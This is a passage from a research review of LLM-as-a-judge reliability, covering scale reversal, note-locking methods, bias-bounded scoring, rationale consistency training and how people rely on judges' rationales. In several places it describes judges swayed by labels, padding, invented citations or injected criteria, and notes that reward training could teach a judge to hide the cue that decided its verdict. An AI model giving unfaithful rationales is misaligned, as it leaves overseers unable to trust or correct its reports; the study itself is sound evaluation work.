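A judge can also depart from its rubric when it turns an assessment into a number. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this by reversing the numbers but keeping the meaning of each level, so that "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions should give an excellent answer a 5 on the first scale and a 1 on the second.

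To compare the two, they convert a reversed score $s^r$ back to the original scale:

$$\tilde{s}^r = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s^r$$

On a five-point scale, a reversed 1 becomes 6 − 1 = 5. They also run the normal rubric twice to get a baseline. The result of the test is the difference between two rates of exact agreement:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

$A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of cases in which two normal runs give the same score, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share in which a normal run and a converted reversed run do. These are some of the results on SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries:

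| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 points |

Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 look equally robust in the third column, but Gemma almost always repeats its own scores at baseline, so reversing the scale reduced its agreement about four times as much as GPT-5.4's.

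Kim and colleagues ran seven judges on five benchmarks, a total of 35 combinations. Agreement fell by more than the variation between repeat runs would explain in 34 combinations and was unchanged in the other. The drop exceeded two percentage points in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the confidence interval was entirely above zero. The largest drop was 33 percentage points, for Gemma-4-31B on a ten-point scale.

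Kim and colleagues call this property "semantic faithfulness". It concerns whether the judge follows the rubric's meaning, which is different from whether its rationale is faithful. The measure counts how often scores change but not by how much, so a move from 4 to 3 counts the same as a move from 5 to 1. Gemma's scores ranked the summarization systems in nearly the same order under both scales (rank correlation 0.96), so many of its score changes were probably small or cancelled out.

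The judges had to write their reasoning before the score, so the two can be compared. A judge might write that a summary is excellent and still give it a 5, even though 5 now means very poor. In that case the assessment is sound but the score is wrong, and a reader could see the mismatch. Alternatively, the reasoning itself might become more critical when the scale is reversed. Kim and colleagues compared only the scores, so their results do not distinguish these cases.

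For six of the seven judges, the largest drop on SummEval was in coherence or relevance and the smallest was in consistency, meaning whether the source document supports the summary's claims. Kim and colleagues suggest that criteria are more robust when the judge can check them against a text. They offer this only as a hypothesis, since safety was among the most affected criteria on another benchmark even though its standards were fairly explicit.

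Averaging a normal score with a converted reversed one usually improved agreement with human labels, but averaging any two runs reduces noise. Kim and colleagues compared this mixed average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs. The mixed average did not clearly beat both in any of 20 settings. It may still help someone who doesn't know which direction suits a particular judge.

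Other details of a rubric also affect scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges. When the judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, a more detailed prompt made them less lenient by up to 28.9 percentage points, although their accuracy rarely changed much. Writing down the criteria therefore does not determine how strictly a judge will apply them.

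### Notes first, then scores

A stricter method controls the steps between reading the texts and giving the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* introduces one called Proof-Before-Preference, for comparing two summaries of a document:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and backs each note with a quotation from the document or the summaries. It may not give a verdict yet.
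2. The notes become fixed, and the judge may no longer edit them.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
4. It adds up the scores, with equal weights unless the user chooses others. The higher total wins, and the judge justifies the result in one sentence that refers to the notes.

Tapwal and colleagues compared this with the plain judge from their label experiments and with structured prompting, which tells the judge to consider the same four criteria but does not fix any notes. Each cell shows the range across the same five small judges.

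| Measure | Plain judge | Structured prompting | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts revised after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift in verdicts towards a padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards a more confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Rationales that match the cue, padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
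| Rationales that match the cue, confident tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

Proof-Before-Preference did best on every measure. The last two rows are weaker evidence than the others because the plain judge wrote two to four sentences, while Proof-Before-Preference allowed only one. A judge that writes a shorter rationale has fewer chances to call a padded summary "detailed".

#### Why structured prompting did worst

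Structured prompting hardly changed how often judges revised their verdicts, and it made them more responsive to padding and confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that structured prompting and Proof-Before-Preference both reduce rationalization, but these results support that claim only for Proof-Before-Preference.

They suggest that a list of criteria gives the judge more ways to reward a superficial edit, because it can score a confident tone as fluency or padding as completeness. That is plausible, but conciseness was also on the list and should have counted against padding.

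The prompt may also be part of the reason. Tapwal and colleagues describe structured prompting as requiring notes and scores for each criterion before the verdict. The prompt they print has no place for either, and its output format puts the verdict before the explanation. If they used it as printed, the judges could name a winner first and then rationalize the choice in terms of the criteria. The results would then be weak evidence about judges that work through each criterion first.

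When the true labels were visible, judges with structured prompting chose summary 1 in 66% to 92% of cases, and plain judges did so in 75% to 100%. Showing the labels moved more verdicts towards summary 1 with structured prompting (55% to 71%) than with the plain judge (29% to 49%), but this comparison makes structured prompting look worse than it was. With structured prompting, judges had called most of the unlabelled pairs ties, so more of their verdicts could move towards summary 1.

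#### How much of the gain comes from ties

Without labels, the plain judge never called a tie. Structured prompting produced ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons, and Proof-Before-Preference in 82% to 94%. A judge that always answered "tie" would never revise a verdict and would ignore every label, so some of the gain could come from picking a winner less often.

Adding up whole-number scores makes ties likely. Suppose the judge gives these scores to two paraphrases of one summary:

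| Criterion | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 4 |
| Completeness | 3 | 4 |
| Conciseness | 4 | 3 |
| Fluency | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

The judge detected two differences that cancel out, leaving a tie. A label that raised one score by one point would break the tie, so coarse totals alone do not make a verdict stable.

Ties alone don't seem to explain the gain. Structured prompting also produced many ties without labels, but most of them disappeared when labels were added. For Gemma-2-9B, for example, ties fell from 840 to 215 out of 1,000 under structured prompting, but only from 937 to 925 under Proof-Before-Preference. When judges did pick a winner, their choices were also steadier under Proof-Before-Preference. Across all five judges, they favoured summary 1 in 51% of choices without labels and 52% with true labels, while under structured prompting the share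 rose from 61% to 92%. This comparison is imperfect, because the few pairs on which judges still picked a winner under Proof-Before-Preference may be those with a real difference in quality, where a label would matter least.

Some judges changed ties to preferences when the labels were corrected. With inverted labels, Gemma-2-9B called 923 ties under Proof-Before-Preference and picked a winner 77 times. After the correction, it revised 22% of its verdicts, or about 220. Even if those included all 77 of its choices, at least about 143 must have been ties. By the same reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B each abandoned some ties.

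Ties were mostly the right answer for these paraphrases, which leaves untested whether Proof-Before-Preference still finds the better summary when there is one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a judge's reliability and validity do not bound each other, so a judge with very stable verdicts may still miss differences that matter. Tapwal and colleagues tested pairs with real differences but do not break those results down by method. A simple check would be to delete an important fact from one of two paraphrases and see whether each method still returns a tie.

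### What the lock secures

Locking the notes prevents the judge from rewriting its evidence to suit a verdict it has already chosen. Judges need some constraint like this, because in Xu's fact-checking experiments, those that had listed evidence on both sides of a claim often still picked one side.

How well the lock works depends on what the judge can see when it scores. The printed prompt for Proof-Before-Preference contains the document, both summaries and their labels, and an instruction to use only the notes. If the judge can still see all of this while scoring, the labels can affect its scores, and the instruction is the only safeguard. A stronger version would send only the notes to a new run of the judge and have a program add up the scores.

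Even in that version, a label can influence the first step, when the judge takes notes. A judge biased towards language models might quote the best sentence of the summary labelled "LLM" and the clumsiest sentence of the other. Every quotation would be accurate, and the scores would follow from the notes. A program can check that a quoted passage exists, but not that it is representative. A false criterion injected by an attacker can also get into the notes.

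When a program adds up the judge's scores, the total depends only on those scores, so its schematic adherence is 1 by construction. Measures of adherence would therefore not reveal whether the judge invented the scores.

An experimenter could test the two steps separately. To test the step from notes to verdict, they could swap the notes on the two summaries, and the scores should swap too. To test the step from texts to notes, they could change the labels while keeping the summaries fixed, and check whether the notes change more than they do between repeat runs. The easiest protection is to hide the labels while the judge writes its notes. Author names can be hidden too, but padding, tone and injected text can't, because they are part of the summary the judge has to read.

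### Whether explicit reasoning makes judges more robust

Reasoning models already write something like notes before their verdict, but these notes have no fixed form and are not locked. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps by running Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on and off. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same after a change that should not matter, averaged over question types.

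| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming a model or a human expert as the author | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Naming the author's gender, race or other group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Adding a random sentence about the author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Making the worse answer longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

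On average, reasoning helped against every change, but it did not help on every type of question. On the hardest chat questions, naming the author changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning than without it.

Reasoning improved consistency by 4.6 points for the random sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter, about as much as it did for the claim about popularity and the author's group. So most of these gains may reflect generally steadier verdicts rather than particular resistance to prejudice or majority opinion. The experimenters also used different sampling settings in the two modes and report no repeat runs. The gains for answer order and length are larger, at about 8 and 10 points, and harder to explain this way.

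For judging safety, explicit criteria worked better than reasoning. Qwen3-4B judged 95.3% of safety cases correctly with a detailed rubric and reasoning mode off, and 87.7% with reasoning mode on and no rubric. The rubric defined proper refusal and needless caution, so the model didn't have to work out the difference itself. The rubric did not help the smallest model in the study, which had 0.6 billion parameters and scored worse than chance with it.

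Larger judges show a similar benefit from reasoning, with exceptions. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to various biases than non-reasoning judges. The comparison is between different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The judges still preferred answers that were longer, attractively formatted or in a particular position.

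Invented citations still sway even recent reasoning judges. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), adding them changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that writes text, including Claude Opus with reasoning. The most robust judge was Kev-4B, a small decision model that selects an option without writing a rationale, and 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed. A judge can therefore do comparatively well against invented citations without reasoning.

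### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

Instead of changing how the judge works, an evaluator can accept that it has biases and adjust its scores afterwards. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, first measure how far scores move when someone makes an irrelevant change to an answer, such as reformatting it. They then pull all scores towards a central value and add random noise. The adjusted scores satisfy

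$$\Pr\big[\,\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\,\big] \le \delta$$

$D$ is the set of answers under evaluation, $D'$ is the same set with one answer changed at random, and $M$ gives the list of adjusted scores for each set. The double bars denote the distance between the two lists. The formula means that an irrelevant change moves the scores by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$. The main results use $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

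Pulling the scores together is what makes this possible. If $x$ is a raw score and $\mu$ is the centre, the adjusted score before noise is $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\mu$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Every change in the scores then shrinks by the factor $\alpha$. If the typical (root-mean-square) change in the raw scores is $S$, a standard inequality gives

$$\Pr\big[\text{adjusted change} > \tau\big] \le \frac{\alpha^2 S^2}{\tau^2}$$

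For a typical change of one point, $\alpha = 0.05$ reduces the right-hand side to 0.01. With a centre of 3, raw scores of 2 and 4 become 2.95 and 3.05. The effect of the bias is 20 times smaller, but so is the difference between a poor answer and a good one. The order of the scores does not change, so if formatting had put the wrong answer on top, that answer stays on top.

The noise does not strengthen the guarantee. The proof sets an upper limit on the noise but no lower limit, because noise can only move the two lists further apart. With this kind of shrinkage, only the noise can change the order of the scores. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. As a matter of presentation, the noise may discourage people from reading much into very small differences.

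Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar claim that the method bounds several biases, including one from schematic adherence. They convert schematic adherence into a sensitivity $S$ of $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, which is about 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini. $S$ has to measure how far scores move when an answer changes, but this figure comes from a regression in which no answer changed. It also counts all unexplained variation as bias, including noise and legitimate differences in weighting between tasks. The proof therefore does not show that the method bounds the effect of hidden criteria.

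The guarantee covers only the answers under evaluation and the kinds of change that the evaluators measured, plus any others whose effect is no larger. If the evaluators overlook a stronger bias, or underestimate one from a small sample, the true risk can exceed $\delta$. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar do not claim that the scores are accurate. The method also leaves the judge's rationale unchanged, so an explanation of why an answer deserves 4 out of 5 could appear next to a score of 3.05.

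## Using rationales to rate, train and audit judges

Evaluators use a judge's rationales directly, though they can also adjust its scores without them. They compare the judge's reasons with human reasons to rate or train the judge, ask a second model to check the reasons, or show them to people deciding whether to accept the verdict. A rationale can suit one use and fail at another, because it can be correct or convincing without giving the real reasons for the verdict.

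### Comparing a judge's reasons with human ones

A judge can choose the right answer for a bad reason, and a count of correct verdicts would not reveal this. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures rationale consistency, which is how many of the human experts' reasons a judge also finds.

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of answers and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split these explanations into single points, kept the concrete criticisms and dropped duplicates. This left 1,000 pairs of answers with three to seven points each, 4.37 on average. The judge under test lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. Another model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1.

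Each human point can match only one of the judge's reasons, and each reason only one point. Without this rule, "B follows the instructions better" might count as a match for a missing name, a broken word limit and a formatting error all at once. Rationale consistency is then

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

where $|H_k|$ is the number of human points for pair $k$, $S_k$ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching can reach, and $N$ is the number of pairs.

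In one pair, the user wanted adverts for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred answer B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3.

| Human point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit adverts | missed | missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | missed | found |
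| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |
| Human points found | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

o3-mini did mention the limit, but only to credit B for its heading, "Under 100 Characters". It also praised B's emoji and its clear labels. o3 reported that at least two of A's adverts had 110 to 120 characters, which is true if hashtags count. It also found the one point against the winning answer, and explained that B still followed the other instructions better.

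Wang and colleagues tested 19 models. The best reached a rationale consistency of about 0.4, which means its rationales matched fewer than two human points per pair. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching.

A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the points a second group of experts would find. In the published examples, each list combines comments from three evaluators, so one competent person working alone might also miss many of the points. The limit of five reasons also caps the score at 5/7, or about 0.71, for a pair with seven human points.

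A judge gets no credit for a good reason that is missing from the human list. In another pair, the user insisted that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. One of GPT-5's reasons was that answer A had overlooked the person the user probably meant, Douglas Hurd, who served in Thatcher's cabinet. One of the experts had also noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the model that prepared the list had discarded the remark as extraneous, so GPT-5's reason had no match.

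### Training a judge on its reasons

Wang and colleagues also used the human points to train generative reward models. Their reward multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}, \qquad R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the verdict agrees with the human one and 0 otherwise. In the second formula, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match, and $|H|$ is the number of human points. The judge therefore scores higher by finding more of the human points and by listing them early.

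Suppose there are four human points and the judge lists five reasons, of which the first, second and fifth match. Its reasons score $(1 + 1 + 3/5)/4 = 0.65$. If the same three matches came third, fourth and fifth, they would score $(1/3 + 1/2 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36$. A wrong verdict would reduce the reward to zero in either case.

For comparison, the researchers trained other judges by rewarding only the verdict. The table shows benchmark scores for Qwen3-30B, the larger of their two base models. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences and ignores style, and JudgeBench uses hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

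| Measure | Before training | Reward for the verdict alone | Reward for reasons and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | not reported | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | not reported | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts. Rationale consistency rose substantially only on the kind of data used in training. On creative writing, with different annotators, the new reward mostly prevented the decline in consistency seen with the verdict-only reward.

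The researchers then used each judge to train a chat model. On creative writing tasks, the model scored 69% when trained with the new judge and 62% when trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21% and 19%, and their margins of error overlap.

Training on the verdict alone made the stated reasons much vaguer. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, and the share that concerned only style rose from 4% to 26%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge stopped checking details because it could earn the same reward by relying on easier cues. That is plausible, but the rationales show only that the judge stopped mentioning details.

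Some of the decline may also come from phrasing. In one pair, both answers listed moves for a video game character, and one human criticism was that answer B left out a section called "Unique Abilities". The verdict-only judge wrote that answer A included all the required sections, including that one. It still scored zero, apparently because it praised A instead of criticizing B. The human lists contain only criticisms, so a judge that describes a difference as a strength can lose credit.

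### Listing human reasons without using them

Rationale consistency measures how well a judge's reasons for a verdict match people's reasons. It does not measure faithfulness, because it does not test what produced the verdict. A judge could learn to list the criticisms people usually make while reaching its verdict in some other way.

Suppose a judge chooses B because a label names an expert as its author, but the judge's rationale lists only the four points that the human experts gave. If the experts also preferred B, the judge earns the full reward of 1. The label cannot be on the experts' list, because they never saw it. If the judge honestly listed the label first, followed by the four points, its reward would fall to $(1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5)/4 = 0.68$. Training on this reward could therefore teach a judge to leave out a cue that decided its verdict.

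One of the paper's own experiments shows that good reasons and good verdicts can occur separately. The researchers trained a judge on a weighted sum of the two scores, with 0.8 on the reasons and 0.2 on the verdict. This makes the penalty for a wrong verdict small, since a list of reasons scored 0.65 gets a total of 0.72 with the right verdict and 0.52 with the wrong one. The resulting judge was slightly more accurate than the one trained on the product of the two scores, with 87.8% on RM-Bench and 83.1% on JudgeBench. But 16.5% of its rationales contradicted its verdict, compared with 0.9% for the judge trained on the product.

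In those contradictory cases, the listed reasons clearly did not determine the verdict. But agreement doesn't show that the reasons did determine it, because a post-hoc rationalization would normally agree with the verdict too. The 0.9% figure therefore shows only that the judge's reasons fit its verdicts.

A better test would be to change the fact that the judge cites as its reason. In the advert example, an experimenter could add the name "Tips" to answer A. If the missing name had influenced the judge, its preference for B should weaken and it should stop giving that reason.

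Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, and these experiments provide no evidence of that.

### Checking a rationale with a second model

A large evaluation produces more rationales than people can read, so evaluators may ask another model to check them. What the second model catches depends heavily on the question they ask it.

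#### True reasons that do not help

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied language models' explanations of denied requests. The decisions, such as whether someone was eligible for public housing, were based on written rules, and the models only explained them. Arunkumar could therefore calculate every reason for a denial exactly, which is impossible with an LLM judge.

In one case, a family had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to bar them under the rules. Gemma-4-12B's explanation was that their assets were too high, which was true. But if the family reduced their assets and applied again, the rules would still bar them because of the home.

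Arunkumar calls an explanation valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. Let $R_1, \dots, R_m$ be the smallest sets of changeable facts that are each enough for a denial, and let $C$ be the changeable facts that the explanation cites. The explanation is valid only if

$$C \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i$$

The explanation therefore has to cite at least one fact from every set. In the housing case, the sets are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets fails.

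Three LLM judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. The last three columns give the AUROC (called AUC in the earlier discussion of probes), which measures how well each rating separates valid explanations from invalid ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

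| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, true reasons | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges approved almost every explanation, and their ratings barely separated explanations with true reasons from those with false ones. This may not be the judges' mistake, because a true reason can still be useless to the applicant. However, the ratings also did little to separate explanations that disclosed a reason the rules had applied from those that did not (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56).

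Asking about the outcome worked very well for GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B, but much less well for Qwen3.8-27B. An evaluator would need some cases with known answers to check whether a given judge can answer the question well. The overall quality ratings may look more accurate than they should, because the judges had just considered the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate request, its AUROC on the same explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

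An LLM judge's rationale can mislead a developer in the same way. If the rationale for the adverts mentioned only the missing name, the developer could add it and still lose because the adverts were too long. Unlike the housing applicant, the developer can easily test the rationale by fixing the fault and rerunning the judge a few times to allow for random variation.

Asking for all the reasons also helps. When Arunkumar added a sentence asking for every rule behind the denial, the share of valid explanations rose by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had the most room to improve. The explanations became longer, and in most of the smaller models a larger share of the cited facts was irrelevant.

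#### Finding flawed or missing steps

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tests whether judges can detect "unfaithful" reasoning, which it defines as reasoning in which a step does not follow from the earlier ones or an essential step is missing. The test therefore concerns whether the reasoning is coherent and complete, not whether it produced the answer.

They took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. In each solution, a language model rewrote one middle step so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. The judges assessed either that step with the text before it, or the whole solution. The judges also assessed the unaltered versions, which shows how often they raise false alarms.

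| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered step flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Correct step flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Altered solution flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Correct solution flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Altered step located exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

The judges assessed single steps fairly well, but they raised far too many false alarms on whole solutions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions contain an error. At its rates, o4-mini would flag about 94 of the flawed ones and about 364 of the 900 correct ones, so only about one warning in five would be justified.

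The judges were also too generous about missing steps. After the researchers removed 70% of the middle steps, the judges' average completeness scores were still 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. The reference score was 2.2, but it came from GPT-4.1 with access to the full solution and no human checked it, so the true size of the error is uncertain.

Judges' rationales could be harder to check than these solutions. o4-mini missed more errors in steps with few mathematical symbols, and most rationales are ordinary prose. All three judges are 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

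#### A checker that believes the explanation

Showing a rationale to a second model can also make that model less critical. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that decide whether an answer about an image is right. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the judges' rejection rate by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. With the explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers that they had called "definitely incorrect" without it.

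Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so the judges must also have accepted more right answers. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the effect. A sensible precaution is to have the second model reach its own verdict before it sees the first judge's rationale.

### What people do with a rationale

There is little controlled evidence on whether an LLM judge's rationale helps people catch its wrong verdicts. In the closest study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built an AI rater that searches the web and decides whether a sentence from a Gemini answer is accurate. The rater is an LLM judge that scores one text at a time, though its task is narrower than comparing two answers.

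The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people working without it. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the rater had low confidence. It was right on only 60.5% of these, so people had good reason to question it. The experiment had ten versions, which showed different parts of the rater's output, and about 70 people took part in each.

People relied too much on the rater when they saw its reasoning together with its verdicts, even though the instructions warned that it could be mistaken. Their accuracy was 86% when the rater was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help, but they did significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

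Search results and quotations from web pages worked better on their own. They raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the rater was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). A judge that must record quotations before scoring would produce similar material. Showing the quotations directly may matter, because *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in earlier studies inspected the evidence behind an AI's sources.

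The study does not show that the reasoning itself misled people. Neither reasoning without verdicts nor the overall verdict alone caused significant harm, but a verdict with a confidence score and no reasoning did cause harm. People may defer because a verdict is combined with supporting information.

The benefits also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people working alone reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences, and the quotations no longer helped on the difficult ones. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now made people less accurate overall.

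#### Explanations of other AI answers

Studies of other AI answers have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed each person AI answers to eight science and mathematics problems that most of the participants could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
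|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |

The table only weakly supports Palod and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Traces increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they helped people as much overall as the two-sided arguments did. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of less than about 14 points could be due to chance, including the apparent benefit of two-sided arguments against wrong answers. In a similar version of Jain and colleagues' experiment, with one full output for each side, people did no better or worse than alone.

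In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the fact, so they could not have been the AI's account of its own reasoning. This shows that people can mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one.

Explanations can also improve decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People were right 72.5% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and its explanation, and 48.5% when they saw only the answer. With explanations, they overruled wrong answers more often, but still less than half the time. Explanations may work better on such questions because readers can check each argument against a short text. By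 contrast, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but didn't make their decisions more accurate on average.

#### Testing this on judges

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) asked people about an LLM judge, but it used general rules that summarized the judge's behaviour, not rationales for single verdicts. Compared with a simpler method, the rules improved people's understanding of the judge only marginally, but people found them significantly more useful. Asking readers whether a rationale helped them is therefore a poor way to find out whether they understand the judge better.

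A proper test would give people a judge's verdicts, half of them wrong, and record how often they accept the right ones and how often the wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly proposes measuring justifications in general by whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The test would need one group that sees no AI output and another that sees only the verdict, because a verdict can sway people even without a rationale. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five annotators chose labels for short quotations. All five agreed in 8% of cases when they worked unaided, and in 38% when they saw a model's suggested labels highlighted.

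### What each use requires

A rationale can reveal a judge's bias only if it is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for the verdict. If a label naming an expert changed the verdict and the rationale doesn't mention the label, a reader won't notice the bias. Agreement with human reasons doesn't show that a rationale is faithful, and neither does approval from a second model. An evaluator who suspects a particular cue can learn more from a swap test, which changes the cue and checks whether the verdict changes, and doesn't require a rationale.

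A rationale used as feedback has to be correct, but it doesn't have to give the judge's real reasons. GPT-4's rationales for the answers on Japanese etiquette were apparently unfaithful but largely correct, so whoever wrote answer A could still learn from them that the answer left out formal meetings. If the writer also wants to win the next comparison, the feedback has to cover every fault that would be enough on its own to lose the comparison.

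A score needs neither property if evaluators have validated it against outcomes, such as human preferences or answers known to be correct. The judge trained on the sum of the two rewards had the highest benchmark accuracy in the study, so it could be a good choice for ranking answers. But one in six of its rationales contradicted its verdict, which makes it a bad choice for feedback. Validation covers only the kinds of text tested, so evaluators need to repeat it when those texts change, for example after a model in training has learned what the judge rewards.
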